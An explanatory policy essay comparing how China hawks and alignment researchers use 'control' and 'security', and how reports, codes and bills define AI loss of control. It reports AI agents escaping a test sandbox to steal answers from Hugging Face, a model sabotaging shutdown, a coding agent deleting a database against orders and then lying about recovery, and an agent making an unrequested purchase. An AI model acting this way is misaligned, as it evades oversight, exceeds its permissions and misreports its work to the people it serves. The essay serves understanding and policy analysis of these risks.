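# What "control" and "security" mean to China hawks and to AI alignment researchers

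## What do the two groups mean by "control"?

In American debates about artificial intelligence (AI), China hawks and alignment researchers both often warn about control and security, but they usually have different dangers in mind. China hawks hold that strategic competition with China should govern US technology policy. They worry that a rival state will obtain the technology, take the lead in it or set the rules for it. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend and stay correctable. They worry about loss of human control, meaning that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. Members of both groups testify to Congress and share some vocabulary, so a listener can agree with a statement but misunderstand what the speaker meant. The evidence on how often this has happened with the word "control" is mixed.

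Both groups use a few of the same terms. A trained AI model consists of numbers called model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches people at most mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Alignment means that a system pursues what people intend. The Office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, defines misalignment as AI systems acting in ways their developers did not intend.

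### The two groups

The hawks' best-known platform in Congress is the House China committee, formally the select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), chaired by John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, and Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, have each introduced a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of Chinese hands, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Some Democrats take the position too. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware joined Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, in a resolution on preserving American "advantage and dominance" in AI. *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) presents this as a matter of winning the race. Much of the written argument comes from Washington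 think tanks such as the Hudson Institute and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD).

Alignment researchers work in universities, in nonprofits and inside the companies that build the most capable models. Gordon Goldstein's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, collects warnings from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both won the Turing Award for computer science, and from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also warned that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

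Some people belong to both groups. Mark Beall (2025), a former Pentagon AI official, urged the House China committee to spread American AI around the world before allies had to take Beijing's. In the same statement he wrote that "the superintelligence race cannot be won – only survived." The AI company Anthropic has also expressed both concerns. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who runs its national-security policy, told senators that the CCP seeks "run-the-table dominance and control of the most critical technologies". *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (Isidore, 2026), a CNN report, described the company's warning six months later that AI developers could lose control of what they build. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, keeps the two meanings separate. His long essay of January 2026 lists distinct dangers, which Semafor summarised as AI itself seizing power, autocratic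 states using AI for repression, and individuals making bioweapons. He also names several remedies, including chip export controls (legal limits on selling chips abroad) and research into safe AI.

### Three things the word leaves unsaid

Control involves a holder, a thing controlled, and somebody or something that could take control away. Speakers rarely specify all three, but most of the ambiguity goes away when they do. The Future of Life Institute, an AI risk advocacy group, advised the White House to protect the presidency from losing power "to an out-of-control AI or rival authority", identifying the holder and both possible takers. Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House China committee, identified the holder when he wrote to Chinese AI companies that nobody wins "if humans lose control of this technology" (quoted in IANS, *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*, 2026).

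The sentence "We must not lose control of superintelligence" leaves almost everything unspecified. A politician might well say it in late 2026. President Trump was talking about superintelligence in public that November, and *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes him in its headline as thinking "it may be too super". "We" could mean the American government, an American company or everybody alive. "Superintelligence" could mean a file of weights, a lead over China or the behaviour of a running system. There are at least five ways to fill in these details, and they call for different policies.

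| What goes wrong | Who had control | Over what | Who has it afterwards | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival steals it | An American company | Exclusive use of the model | The company and the rival | Secrecy |
| A rival builds it first | Nobody yet; the US had a lead | The lead | The rival | Speed |
| A rival sets its standards | The US and its allies | The rules and equipment other countries adopt | The rival | Trade rules |
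| A company withholds it from the state | The US government, or so it expected | Access to the model and a say in its use | The company | State authority |
| The system stops obeying anyone | People in general | What the system does | Nobody | Testing, or slowing down |

Theft is the simplest case, though "lose control" doesn't quite describe it. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the company can still run its model, change it or switch it off. It loses only the power to keep others from using the model. A rival may not even need the weights. In distillation, the rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. Goldstein recounts Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese start-ups used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million conversations with its Claude model. The House Select Committee on the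 CCP has backed a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, to set up a process against this. The natural answer to theft is secrecy, which means guarding the weights, vetting staff and closing suspicious accounts. None of these measures would help with a model that misbehaves while securely in the company's hands. Alignment researchers still have their own reason to care about theft, because a thief can strip out the developer's safeguards, and Goldstein raises that worry too.

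If the fear is that China will build advanced AI first, the sample sentence is odd, because nobody can control something that hasn't been built. The speaker wants to keep a lead. *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI. If that is the biggest risk, the United States should build faster and deny China the means to keep up, but alignment researchers want to slow down. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) describes both Anthropic researchers' warning that rogue superintelligence could destroy humanity and the risk that any move to slow American companies could give China an advantage.

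Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points to a weakness in the case for racing. The case depends on AI becoming powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong. If it does become that powerful, Bauschard asks, "why should we assume the United States will still control it?" A hawk can answer that losing control of AI is less likely, or easier to fix, than Chinese dominance. That would be a disagreement about facts, which defining terms won't settle. Other hawks accept the danger but rank it lower. *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, treats limiting "a technology that can easily get out of control" as something for normal times, but argues that those times are over because every delay helps Xi Jinping.

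A country can also lose control more slowly, through technical standards. If it buys its chips, cloud services and models from one supplier, it tends to get that supplier's defaults too. A commentary in The Washington Times (2026) complains that the Chinese model DeepSeek censored criticism of the CCP while it climbed the American app charts, and warns that China could come to set "the rules of the road". *China Could Win AI Fight* (FDD, Daily Caller, 2025) predicts that if other countries build on Chinese technology, Beijing will "cement unprecedented global control". *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Audrye Wong, 2026) extends the concern to formal rules. It describes Chinese diplomats promoting their country's part in United Nations frameworks while the norms are still open and writing them brings an advantage. Washington usually responds by selling American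 technology to friendly countries and restricting what China can buy.

The two groups also use the word "alignment" differently. In a written statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, Huey-Meei Chang wanted liberal democracies rather than the CCP to "determine how AI 'aligns' with human values". Nury Turkel, in the 2025 Hudson report *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*, recommends American AI as "aligned with democratic values". Chang and Turkel are asking whose values a system will follow. Alignment researchers ask whether anyone can reliably get a system to follow the values they picked, a problem Washington and Beijing both have.

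In June 2026, the debate over control of AI was about which Americans should be in charge. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national-security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Senior officials had reportedly discussed having the government take equity stakes in the big AI companies, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A 2026 commentary in PJ Media treats Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon over which uses of its models the company could refuse as a sign that companies have their own priorities. It also recalls that Dean Ball, later a White House adviser on AI, objected in 2024 to giving the government "command-and-control powers" over AI development. By September 2026, Ball worked at OpenAI and was writing about "self-sovereign" AI agents that operate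 beyond human control, Axios reported. Ball has therefore used "control" for both government power over AI development and human power over AI agents, and the context made his meaning clear each time.

That leaves the alignment researchers' own meaning, in which control passes to no rival and no company. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, put it as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. A small real example came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models, to steal the answers to their test. China gained nothing from this and no thief was involved. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its development of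 new models. More secrecy would not have prevented the break-out, and more speed would probably have made one likelier. The remedies on offer are testing and slowing down: Anthropic asked in June for the option of a temporary pause, and in July staff from several AI companies urged Washington to support an international effort to build tools that would let the world "pace" development, according to Fortune (2026). (Researchers also use "AI control" as the name of a research programme on overseeing models that nobody can yet trust.)

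Hawks can understand this meaning. In *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (The National Interest, 2026), Leah Siskind of FDD discusses the Hugging Face break-in and understands what AI companies mean when they say a model is getting out of control. But she doesn't accept that this excuses them from responsibility. People lowered the models' safety limits for the test, designed the sealed environment, and gave the agents a tool that could reach the internet. Siskind asks why AI leaders "feign helplessness, as if they have no control over what they produce".

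"Control" also has uses that the five completions don't cover. Goldstein's "crisis of control" includes both models that go rogue and malevolent people who use AI to design weapons. The second is weaponization, the deliberate use of AI to do harm. *AI National Security Scenarios* lists "global tyranny due to AI control by a single unconstrained actor" separately from loss of control to a rogue superintelligence. In the tyranny case, the AI is dangerous because it obeys its owner completely.

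### How national-security speakers use the word

The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on AI on June 11, 2026. Its notice, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), names four witnesses: Mike Flynn of a technology trade association, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, and Sarah Myers West of AI Now, a group that studies the industry's economic and social effects. None of them was an alignment researcher, although Anthropic had published its warning about AI that builds its own successors a week earlier.

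Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, said the country could not let China "gain a technological edge in artificial intelligence". The Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing Focused on Affordability, American Innovation* (2026) gives his remarks in full, and the word "control" appears in them once, in "export control policy". Quaggin's *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (2026) reports that Banks told the hearing the leading nation "will set the terms of the world's economy". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, attacked the administration's AI policy and then asked Feith how much to worry about advanced chips reaching China. He replied, "I think, very worried", according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). Warren also said that risks from AI were getting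 nearer, but the ones she spelled out were a rigged economy and millions of chips going to China.

*AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), a prepared statement, is a very clear example of the rivalry view. Feith, who had served on the National Security Council, says America has a "compute advantage", compute being the chips and data centres that train and run AI. He puts Nvidia's best chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's, and cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1–2% as much advanced computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. But China is eroding this advantage. By the median estimate he quotes, smugglers had moved about 660,000 chips' worth of computing power into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total (the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million). Chinese firms also rent American chips through the cloud and distil American models. Feith closes by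 asking Congress to deny China what it needs "to overtake us".

Every time Feith writes "control" in the body of the statement, he means export controls. He uses "align" and "alignment" to talk about getting allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match America's rules. He mentions Anthropic's Mythos model twice, once as "a warning of how powerful AI-enabled cyber capabilities may become". His worry there is what people could do with such a model, and he does not discuss the possibility that a model might act on its own.

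Feith's vocabulary is typical. Turkel writes of America "losing its competitive edge". At a House hearing in early 2026, Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, said "we are on the precipice of losing the AI race". Roll Call (2026) reported that Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried that such language had become commonplace. Bill Drexel, who is also at Hudson, observes in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) that talk in Washington of losing the race quickly turns to military and economic advantage.

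Hawks sometimes say "control", but nearly always about controlling something other than the AI system. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote of China's goal of "controlling the AI market by 2030" in *The United States Must Win the AI Race* (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2023). Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator from Arizona, wanted to make sure "that we control this global AI agenda" (Bacall, 2025, *Kyrsten Sinema warns US adversary will program AI with 'Chinese values'*). A report by the House Select Committee on the CCP opens by claiming that America and its allies "still control the key chokepoints", meaning chips and the machines that make them. These hawks describe the prospect of China pulling ahead as losing the race, the lead or the edge, not as "losing control of AI".

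This limits how much confusion we can blame on the word. Somebody who hears "we are losing our edge to China" is unlikely to think of an AI that disobeys people. Confusion is more likely when "control" has a vague object, such as "the future of AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opened his Washington Post opinion piece *Who will control the future of AI?* (July 2024) with that question. An alignment researcher could think the question is whether people will stay in charge of their machines, but Altman offered a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and authoritarian AI.

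## How do researchers and lawmakers define "loss of control"?

"Loss of control" has no settled meaning, though lawmakers in California, Washington and Brussels have used the phrase in bills and codes since 2025. Alignment researchers generally mean that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, compared existing definitions. Some apply only to AI that is more intelligent than people, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Some refer to control and others to oversight, and they differ on whether people could ever regain it.

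Older industries were little help in defining "loss of control" for AI. Car-safety regulators use the phrase for a vehicle that leaves the driver's intended path, and nuclear regulators sometimes use it for missing radioactive material. In US defence documents, it can refer to an adversary taking over an autonomous or nuclear weapon, or to stolen information. A defence official could therefore easily misread "loss of control of AI" as theft, though Stix and colleagues don't report anyone doing so.

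### Nine definitions

Large groups of experts worked out two of the definitions, one for the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, and one for the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Stix and colleagues also quote a statement from a 2025 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Shanghai, the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, the RAND report on emergency preparedness, and an action plan by the firm Gladstone AI that pairs loss of control with weaponization. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), defines the term for policymakers and national-security readers.

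The other two come from American legislators. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, define the term in a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. California uses the term in SB 53, its law on the most powerful ("frontier") models, whose text is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Source | Operative words | Who loses control | Over what | How lastingly |
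|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control" | Everyone | One or more general-purpose AI systems | Perhaps for good |
| Singapore Consensus | "outside of human control", again with "no clear path" back | Humans | Advanced AI, such as AGI | Perhaps for good |
| IDAIS statement | "outside of anyone's control, posing catastrophic and existential risks" | Everyone | One or more general-purpose AI systems | Unstated |
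| RAND | "human oversight fails to adequately constrain" the AI | Human overseers | An autonomous, general-purpose AI | Unstated |
| Gladstone AI | "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact" | Everyone | A future AI system | Apparently for good |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes | "The human operator" | What the system brings about | Until someone can reverse it |
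| EU Code | "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Humans | A model | Unstated |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Seven alternatives, such as "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" | Designers or operators | Any AI system | No minimum |
| SB 53 | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Unstated | A frontier model | No minimum, but someone must get hurt |

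Loss of control has arguably already happened under the EU Code's definition, because a user whose model cheats on a test isn't reliably directing it. It hasn't happened under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because the user can stop the model and start again.

### Apollo's degrees of loss of control

In its summary of Stix and colleagues' *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research complains that policymakers have to act without "an actionable, shared understanding" of the term. Stix and colleagues fear that officials will miss real early warnings, and that people will raise false alarms over small failures, leading others to dismiss the whole danger as speculation. Since the definitions didn't settle what the term means, the team looked at the events that researchers describe.

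They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. They used that estimate to represent both severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Because the estimates range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, they used a logarithmic scale, on which the score is 100 × log(damage in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion). A dollar of damage scores 0 and human extinction scores about 100.

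This gave them three degrees of loss of control. Deviation is easy to contain and causes less than about $1.4 billion in damage, or 62 on the scale. In a 2011 assessment, US homeland-security officials counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and the $1.4 billion limit is that figure adjusted for inflation. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here. In one, an AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal while hospitals and ports slow drastically, but people eventually get the systems offline. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be, and it covers the other four scenarios, which all end in extinction.

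Stix and colleagues count only the bounded and strict degrees as loss of control, not Deviation. They give two real examples of Deviation. A coding agent wiped a company's live database despite explicit orders to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

The boundaries are less exact than the dollar figures make them look. No scenario falls between $1.4 billion and $30 billion, so the lower boundary was borrowed rather than derived from the data. The method also uses one number for both severity and persistence, so it can't represent a disaster that is severe but brief, or mild but permanent. Stix and colleagues list such cases as future research. They also leave out human disempowerment, in which people gradually lose influence over events, because its outcome is too uncertain to estimate in dollars.

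Their practical advice starts from another disagreement. Researchers don't agree on which dangerous abilities matter, what each consists of (for example, whether a model must be able to copy itself) or how much is too much, which complicates the obvious way to prevent loss of control, testing each model for dangerous abilities and tendencies. For AI that does AI research, Anthropic's threshold is whether a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, while Google DeepMind's is whether it has substantially sped up progress. Nobody has a good way to assess several abilities together either.

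So Stix and colleagues turn to three factors that people can set from outside the system. The first is the deployment context. A model that transcribes old documents for an army poses much less risk than one that helps it choose targets. The second is what they call affordances, the means a system has of affecting the world, such as an internet connection or an email account. The third is permissions. An agent with access to a social media site, for example, might be allowed to read posts but not to publish them. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the affordances and permissions its task needs. Computer-security staff already work this way, and a defence ministry could adopt the rule without taking a position on superintelligence.

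Stix and colleagues don't expect these limits to last. As AI gets more useful, companies and governments will want to give it more access, including for geopolitical advantage, so rivalry is one cause of lost control in their account. Eventually, they argue, society will reach a "state of vulnerability", in which one malfunction is enough to cause loss of control. Nobody can prove in advance that a complex system will never malfunction, so "every deployment is a roll of the dice". This means the risk isn't zero, but it could still be small. Most malfunctions don't cause billion-dollar disasters, and they give no estimate of how often one would.

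### IST's warning levels

With their IST paper, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wanted to reach people who think in terms of threats. One co-author, Steven Kelly, came from the National Security Council and the FBI. Their working group of AI companies, researchers and policy experts thought policymakers lacked a general awareness of the problem, and two simulated crises confirmed this. The paper therefore borrows "indications and warning", a method American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop build-ups. An indicator is something to watch for, and an indication is a documented sighting of it.

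They propose seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply
- manipulation of users or operators
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- goal misgeneralization, or learning the wrong goal in training
- drift, a gradual loss of alignment during use

The warning levels run from 0 to 5. At Level 0 nobody has seen any indications, and at Level 1 they occur only in research. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 means consistent patterns across deployments. Level 4 means widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5 control has broken down and corrective measures don't work.

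This scale offers a good deal to a defence audience, which already knows the systems it was modelled on, DEFCON (the American scale of military readiness) and Britain's terrorism threat levels. Officials can agree beforehand on what response each level should trigger. They can also follow incidents without first accepting a theory about machine minds. In tests by Palisade Research, for example, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but, for some models, didn't end it.

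In the US military's definition, an indicator reflects "the intention or capability of an adversary". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote this definition but replace the adversary's intention or capability with the behaviour of an AI system. An intelligence officer may well keep looking for hostile intent, which could help detect scheming but not goal misgeneralization. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going right. It had learned the wrong goal but had no hostile intent.

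The authors also leave out AGI, and with it much of what worries alignment researchers most. They don't say which level applies today, and their scale makes that hard to determine. They report that the agent that wiped the database also created over 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. They see deception, self-preservation and scheming in the case. Their list for Level 4 includes concealment, measurable harm and three indicators in a single case, all of which apply here. Yet they also call the event isolated, which suggests Level 2, and they don't make clear whether Level 4 requires everything on the list. Stix and colleagues wouldn't call it loss of control at all. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 is also hard to place on the scale, because it began in a test but did its damage outside.

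### What the legal texts cover

The EU Code has the broadest backing. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It is voluntary, but companies can use it to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, explains that loss of control is one of four risks that providers following the Code must always assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive hacking, and harmful manipulation.

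The European Commission and the EU's AI Board judged the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Act's rules on general-purpose models began to apply the next day. They became enforceable for new models in August 2026 and will become enforceable for older ones in August 2027, according to the timetable in IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data-protection regulator. For companies that sign the Code, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow it. In a statement published with the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the rules for the most advanced models.

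California's SB 53 uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the law as Chapter 138 of the state's 2025 statutes, dated 29 September. Developers must report a loss of control within 15 days as a "critical safety incident", but only if it causes death or bodily injury. Theft of model weights is a separate incident with the same condition. The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but only if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

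Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on the day SB 53 became law. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, and PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists it as still at the committee stage. The bill would require developers of the largest models to submit to testing by the Department of Energy and would fine those who refuse at least $1 million a day. Its definition of loss of control lists seven alternatives joined by "or", so any one is enough, and only the last mentions harm. The first is that a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which would include a chatbot that writes six lines when its operator asked for five.

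Both American texts treat the hawks' worry separately from loss of control. In the California text that worry is theft of model weights, and in the Senate bill it is weaponization by a foreign adversary.

### Three cases

| Definition | A foreign army runs stolen weights | An agent resists shutdown for an hour | Dependence on systems nobody can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | No | No | Yes |
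| Singapore Consensus | No | No | Yes |
| IDAIS statement | No | No | If catastrophic |
| RAND | No | Only if potentially catastrophic | Probably |
| Gladstone AI | No | No | Arguably |
| Stix and colleagues | No | No, unless damage passes about $1.4 billion | Left out |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | No | A warning sign only | Discussed, but no indicator for it |
| EU Code | No | Literally yes, in context probably not | Arguably |
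| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Arguably, and separately as weaponization | Yes | Probably not |
| SB 53 | No, but reportable as theft if someone gets hurt | Only if someone gets hurt | Probably not |

Suppose a foreign army steals a model's weights, and the model does whatever the army orders. A China hawk would call this a disaster, but under almost every definition it isn't loss of control. The system isn't "outside of anyone's control", because the army controls it. The Singapore wording doesn't fit either, because the soldiers are human. Stix and colleagues require a malfunction, and a model that follows orders hasn't malfunctioned. IST treats malicious use as a different category of risk.

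The Senate bill may be an exception. One of the alternatives in its definition is a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". American designers surely didn't intend their model to plan a Chinese artillery strike, so on a literal reading the theft counts as loss of control. But the new operators did intend it, and the wording is unclear when designers and operators want different things. The bill lists weaponization separately, so nobody would need to rely on this reading.

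Suppose an agent disables its shutdown script and keeps working on its task for an hour, until an engineer cuts the power. Nobody gets hurt. Under the Senate bill this is loss of control, because the agent subverted a shutdown mechanism and the bill sets no minimum duration or damage. It also fits the EU wording, because people couldn't reliably shut the model down. But in cases of doubt, the Code's signatories are supposed to consider how severe and likely the harm is, and whether the risk is "systemic". Stix and colleagues argue that the systemic requirement excludes minor failures from the Code.

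The International AI Safety Report would not count this as loss of control, because the engineer had a clear path to regaining control and took it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues would record an indication of self-preserving behaviour, at Level 1 if it happened in a laboratory and probably Level 2 in ordinary use. Stix and colleagues would class it as Deviation, but that could change if the agent were running a national power grid, because that hour might cost more than $1.4 billion.

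People could also lose control by becoming dependent on AI, even if nobody steals it and it never disobeys. In this scenario, banks, ministries and armies hand over more and more decisions because AI makes them well, until the people who could have overruled it have left and nobody dares switch it off. Bengio calls this kind of scenario "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Some national-security writers recognise the risk too. Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang warned in 2025 that militaries and companies could "grow so dependent on automation that humans no longer have meaningful control".

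Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who quote both, distinguish loss of control *of* AI from loss of control *to* AI. They compare the second to Soviet citizens gradually ceding their property and freedom of speech to the party. But their definition requires a system to diverge from "authorized constraints", which doesn't happen when people have authorised everything the system does. Their seven indicators all describe a system's behaviour, so a country could become wholly dependent on AI without triggering any of them.

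The legal texts cover gradual dependence on AI little better. The EU wording applies if nobody can shut the systems down, but each provider assesses its own model, and the dependence may come from many models together. Systems that follow their instructions meet none of the first six alternatives in the Senate bill, and the seventh requires unpredictable behaviour. California's category of catastrophic risk requires a single incident, and gradual dependence might never cause one.

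## What changes when "security" replaces "safety"?

Politicians were using "security" to defend incompatible policies long before the debate over AI. The Yale political scientist Arnold Wolfers warned in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952) that a popular phrase may seem to offer a broad consensus while letting everyone "label whatever policy he favors with an attractive and possibly deceptive name". One of his examples was the St. Lawrence Seaway, a plan to open the Great Lakes to ocean-going ships. Supporters stressed its value for wartime defence, and some opponents stressed how easily an enemy could attack it. Both sides appealed to national security, so the phrase couldn't help anyone choose between them.

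Wolfers took security to mean protection of things a nation already values, and he pointed out that a nation can have more or less of it. An appeal for "more security" therefore leaves open what to protect, how to protect it, and how much to give up for it. A nation might protect only its independence and territory, or its investments abroad as well. After the First World War, France wanted protection from Germany through military superiority, while President Wilson expected more from treating the loser fairly. Each increase in security uses up money or freedom that people also value, and beyond some point a country's weapons frighten its neighbours into arming too, which cancels the gain.

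Wolfers thought the phrase still had meaning. People who use it, he wrote, usually fear that their country underestimates dangers from abroad, and they usually want protection through power. That describes today's China hawks well. Wolfers asked only that they specify how much security they wanted and by what means. David Baldwin, who later built on Wolfers's article, added that without clear concepts scholars "talk past each other" and policymakers struggle to tell one policy from another.

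Most of this applies to AI. Two senators can agree that AI is a matter of national security without agreeing whether to protect America's lead, its power grid or people's ability to switch a system off. But Wolfers assumed that danger comes from somebody with intentions, and he thought the cheapest policy was often to persuade an opponent to stop wanting to attack. That policy can't work when the danger comes from a model that has learned the wrong goal.

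### Faults and adversaries

*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a commentary by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, explains that people say "safety" about things that might be faulty, such as aircraft and nuclear plants, and "security" when they fear an attack, as at airports. Chinese uses one word for both meanings. In AI, "safety" often also covers harm from how people use a system.

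The main practical difference is that security deals with adversaries, who adapt. A cracked engine part doesn't move when an inspector looks for it, but a smuggler who learns that guards check shoes will hide the knife elsewhere. Safety engineers can therefore estimate how often a part will fail, while security staff have to assume that someone is looking for gaps in their checks.

Advanced AI makes this distinction harder to apply. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, nobody may have meant any harm, but testing it is rather like trying to catch a spy. Researchers in the "AI control" programme therefore plan for a model that may be working against them, which an alignment researcher can fairly call security work.

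The phrase "AI security" has at least three meanings. A company may use it to mean protecting its models from thieves. A defence ministry may mean protecting the country from people who use AI to break into networks or design a pathogen. An alignment researcher may mean protecting people from the model itself, which most English speakers would call safety.

A developer can achieve one of these aims without advancing the others. Filters that stop a model from helping a terrorist, for example, won't stop an agent from deleting its user's database. The aims can also conflict. Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers examine them for hidden faults, but it also lets a hostile army download them.

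### The British institute

Britain set up the first state-backed AI safety institute in November 2023, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Its mission, according to its founding document, was to keep Britain and humanity from being surprised by rapid advances in AI. The institute planned to test models for loss of control, dangerous uses, effects on society and weak safeguards. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute.

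The government's explanations of the change are not entirely consistent. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which have a human culprit. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse, in partnership with the Home Office. GovInsider quotes the government's promise that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

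Yet Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, claimed that security had been the focus "from the start", as UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported. On the day he sent the letter, Kyle gave Parliament a written statement, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces. In it he cited Bengio's International AI Safety Report, warned that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and called the renamed institute critical to dealing with these risks. The statement suggests that the institute had not given up on loss of human control, although a reader of the letter alone would conclude that it had.

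The institute's later work supports the statement. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes the institute's first grants under the new name, which offered researchers up to £200,000 each for protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and ensuring "oversight and control of these highly capable systems". In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. In July it launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund that started with £15 million. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that success on its tests of self-copying skills had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

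In Britain, work on loss of human control continued after the government took "safety" out of the institute's name, and funding for that work grew. The government dropped bias and free speech as topics. By mid-2026 the institute was part of the Cabinet Office, and its mission, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute*, was to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Those risks include both malicious people and misbehaving models.

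### The American institute

The United States removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute four months after Britain did, but didn't replace it with "security". The Biden administration had created the US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department to study risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

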